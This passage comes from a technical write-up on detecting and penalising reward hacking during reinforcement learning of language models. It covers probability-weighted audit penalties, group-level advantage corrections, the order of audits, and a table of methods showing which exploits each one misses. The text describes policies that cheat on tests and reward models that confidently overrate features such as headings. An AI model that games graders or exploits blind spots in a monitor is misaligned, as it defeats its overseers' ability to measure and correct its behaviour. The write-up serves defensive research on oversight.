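If the budget allows for checking 28% of the passing answers, the training code can divide the penalty for each caught cheat by 0.28 to make up for the cheats that are missed. This produced the score of −5.94 in the earlier example, where dividing by the spread of the scores capped that score's effect.

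Correcting the whole group after normalization avoids the cap. In that group of four cheats and four failures, each cheat has an advantage of +0.94 before the audit and would have −0.94 after a complete one, a change of −1.87. If the algorithm audits the whole group with a probability of 0.28, it can divide this change by 0.28 and add the result to the original advantage:

$$0.94 + \frac{-1.87}{0.28} \approx -5.75$$

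The other 72% of the time, the advantage stays at +0.94. The average is −0.94, the same as with a complete audit.

The experiments support this explanation. When the team corrected scores individually and didn't divide by the spread, cheating fell below 1% of answers late in training. In one run that kept the division, it stayed at 19%. The whole-group correction also reduced cheating, to between 0.4% and 2.2% across three seeds.

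But rare corrections of −5.75 make training noisy. Policies trained this way were 8 to 11.5 percentage points less accurate on held-out arithmetic problems than those trained with the paper's preferred method. That method audits whole groups in order, from the fewest passing answers to the most, because GRPO reinforces a cheat most strongly when few other answers pass. On LeetCode, it cut cheating on held-out problems to 0.3% or less, while auditing groups in random order left cheating between 49% and 62% and used nearly twice as many checks. With an audit budget of 10% instead of 33%, however, the preferred method also failed.

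The whole-group correction could also work with a learned reward model, since it needs only two sets of scores for the audited group. The preferred order couldn't be used unchanged, because it relies on a count of passing answers, which real-valued scores don't provide.

### Errors the reward model makes confidently

The methods differ in what they require and in which errors they miss:

| Method | What it needs | Exploits it can miss |
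|---|---|---|
| UWO | Several reward models | Those that all the models overrate |
| AdvPO | Last-layer features and the preference data | Those with familiar features |
| BSPO | A reward model that also predicts tokens, and a critic | Those written in familiar wording |
| SignCert-PO | The last layer and its features | Those with a large lead and typical features |
| STAR-GRPO | A second score for every answer | Those that both evaluators overrate |
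| Audits | A stronger evaluator for some groups | Those in unaudited groups, or that the stronger evaluator also overrates |

Suppose annotators often preferred answers with headings, even when the advice was no better. The preference data then contain many such answers, so a new answer with headings has similar features and wording to the training examples. Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds will probably all learn to favour headings. If the bonus for headings is large, the radius in SignCert-PO is also large. The first four methods would therefore give little sign that the score is wrong.

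A second evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the reward model's bias. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both evaluators' scores by the same amount, no test based on the difference between the scores can detect it better than guessing. Two language models that both overrate headings would come close to this case.

A stronger evaluator can correct even the reward model's confident errors, but only if it audits the groups that contain them. Choosing groups with one of the cheaper uncertainty measures would save money but direct audits away from those errors. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* avoids this problem by ordering audits according to how strongly training would reinforce an uncaught cheat. With a learned reward model, the closest equivalent might be to audit groups in which one answer scores far above the rest, whether or not the reward model seems certain.
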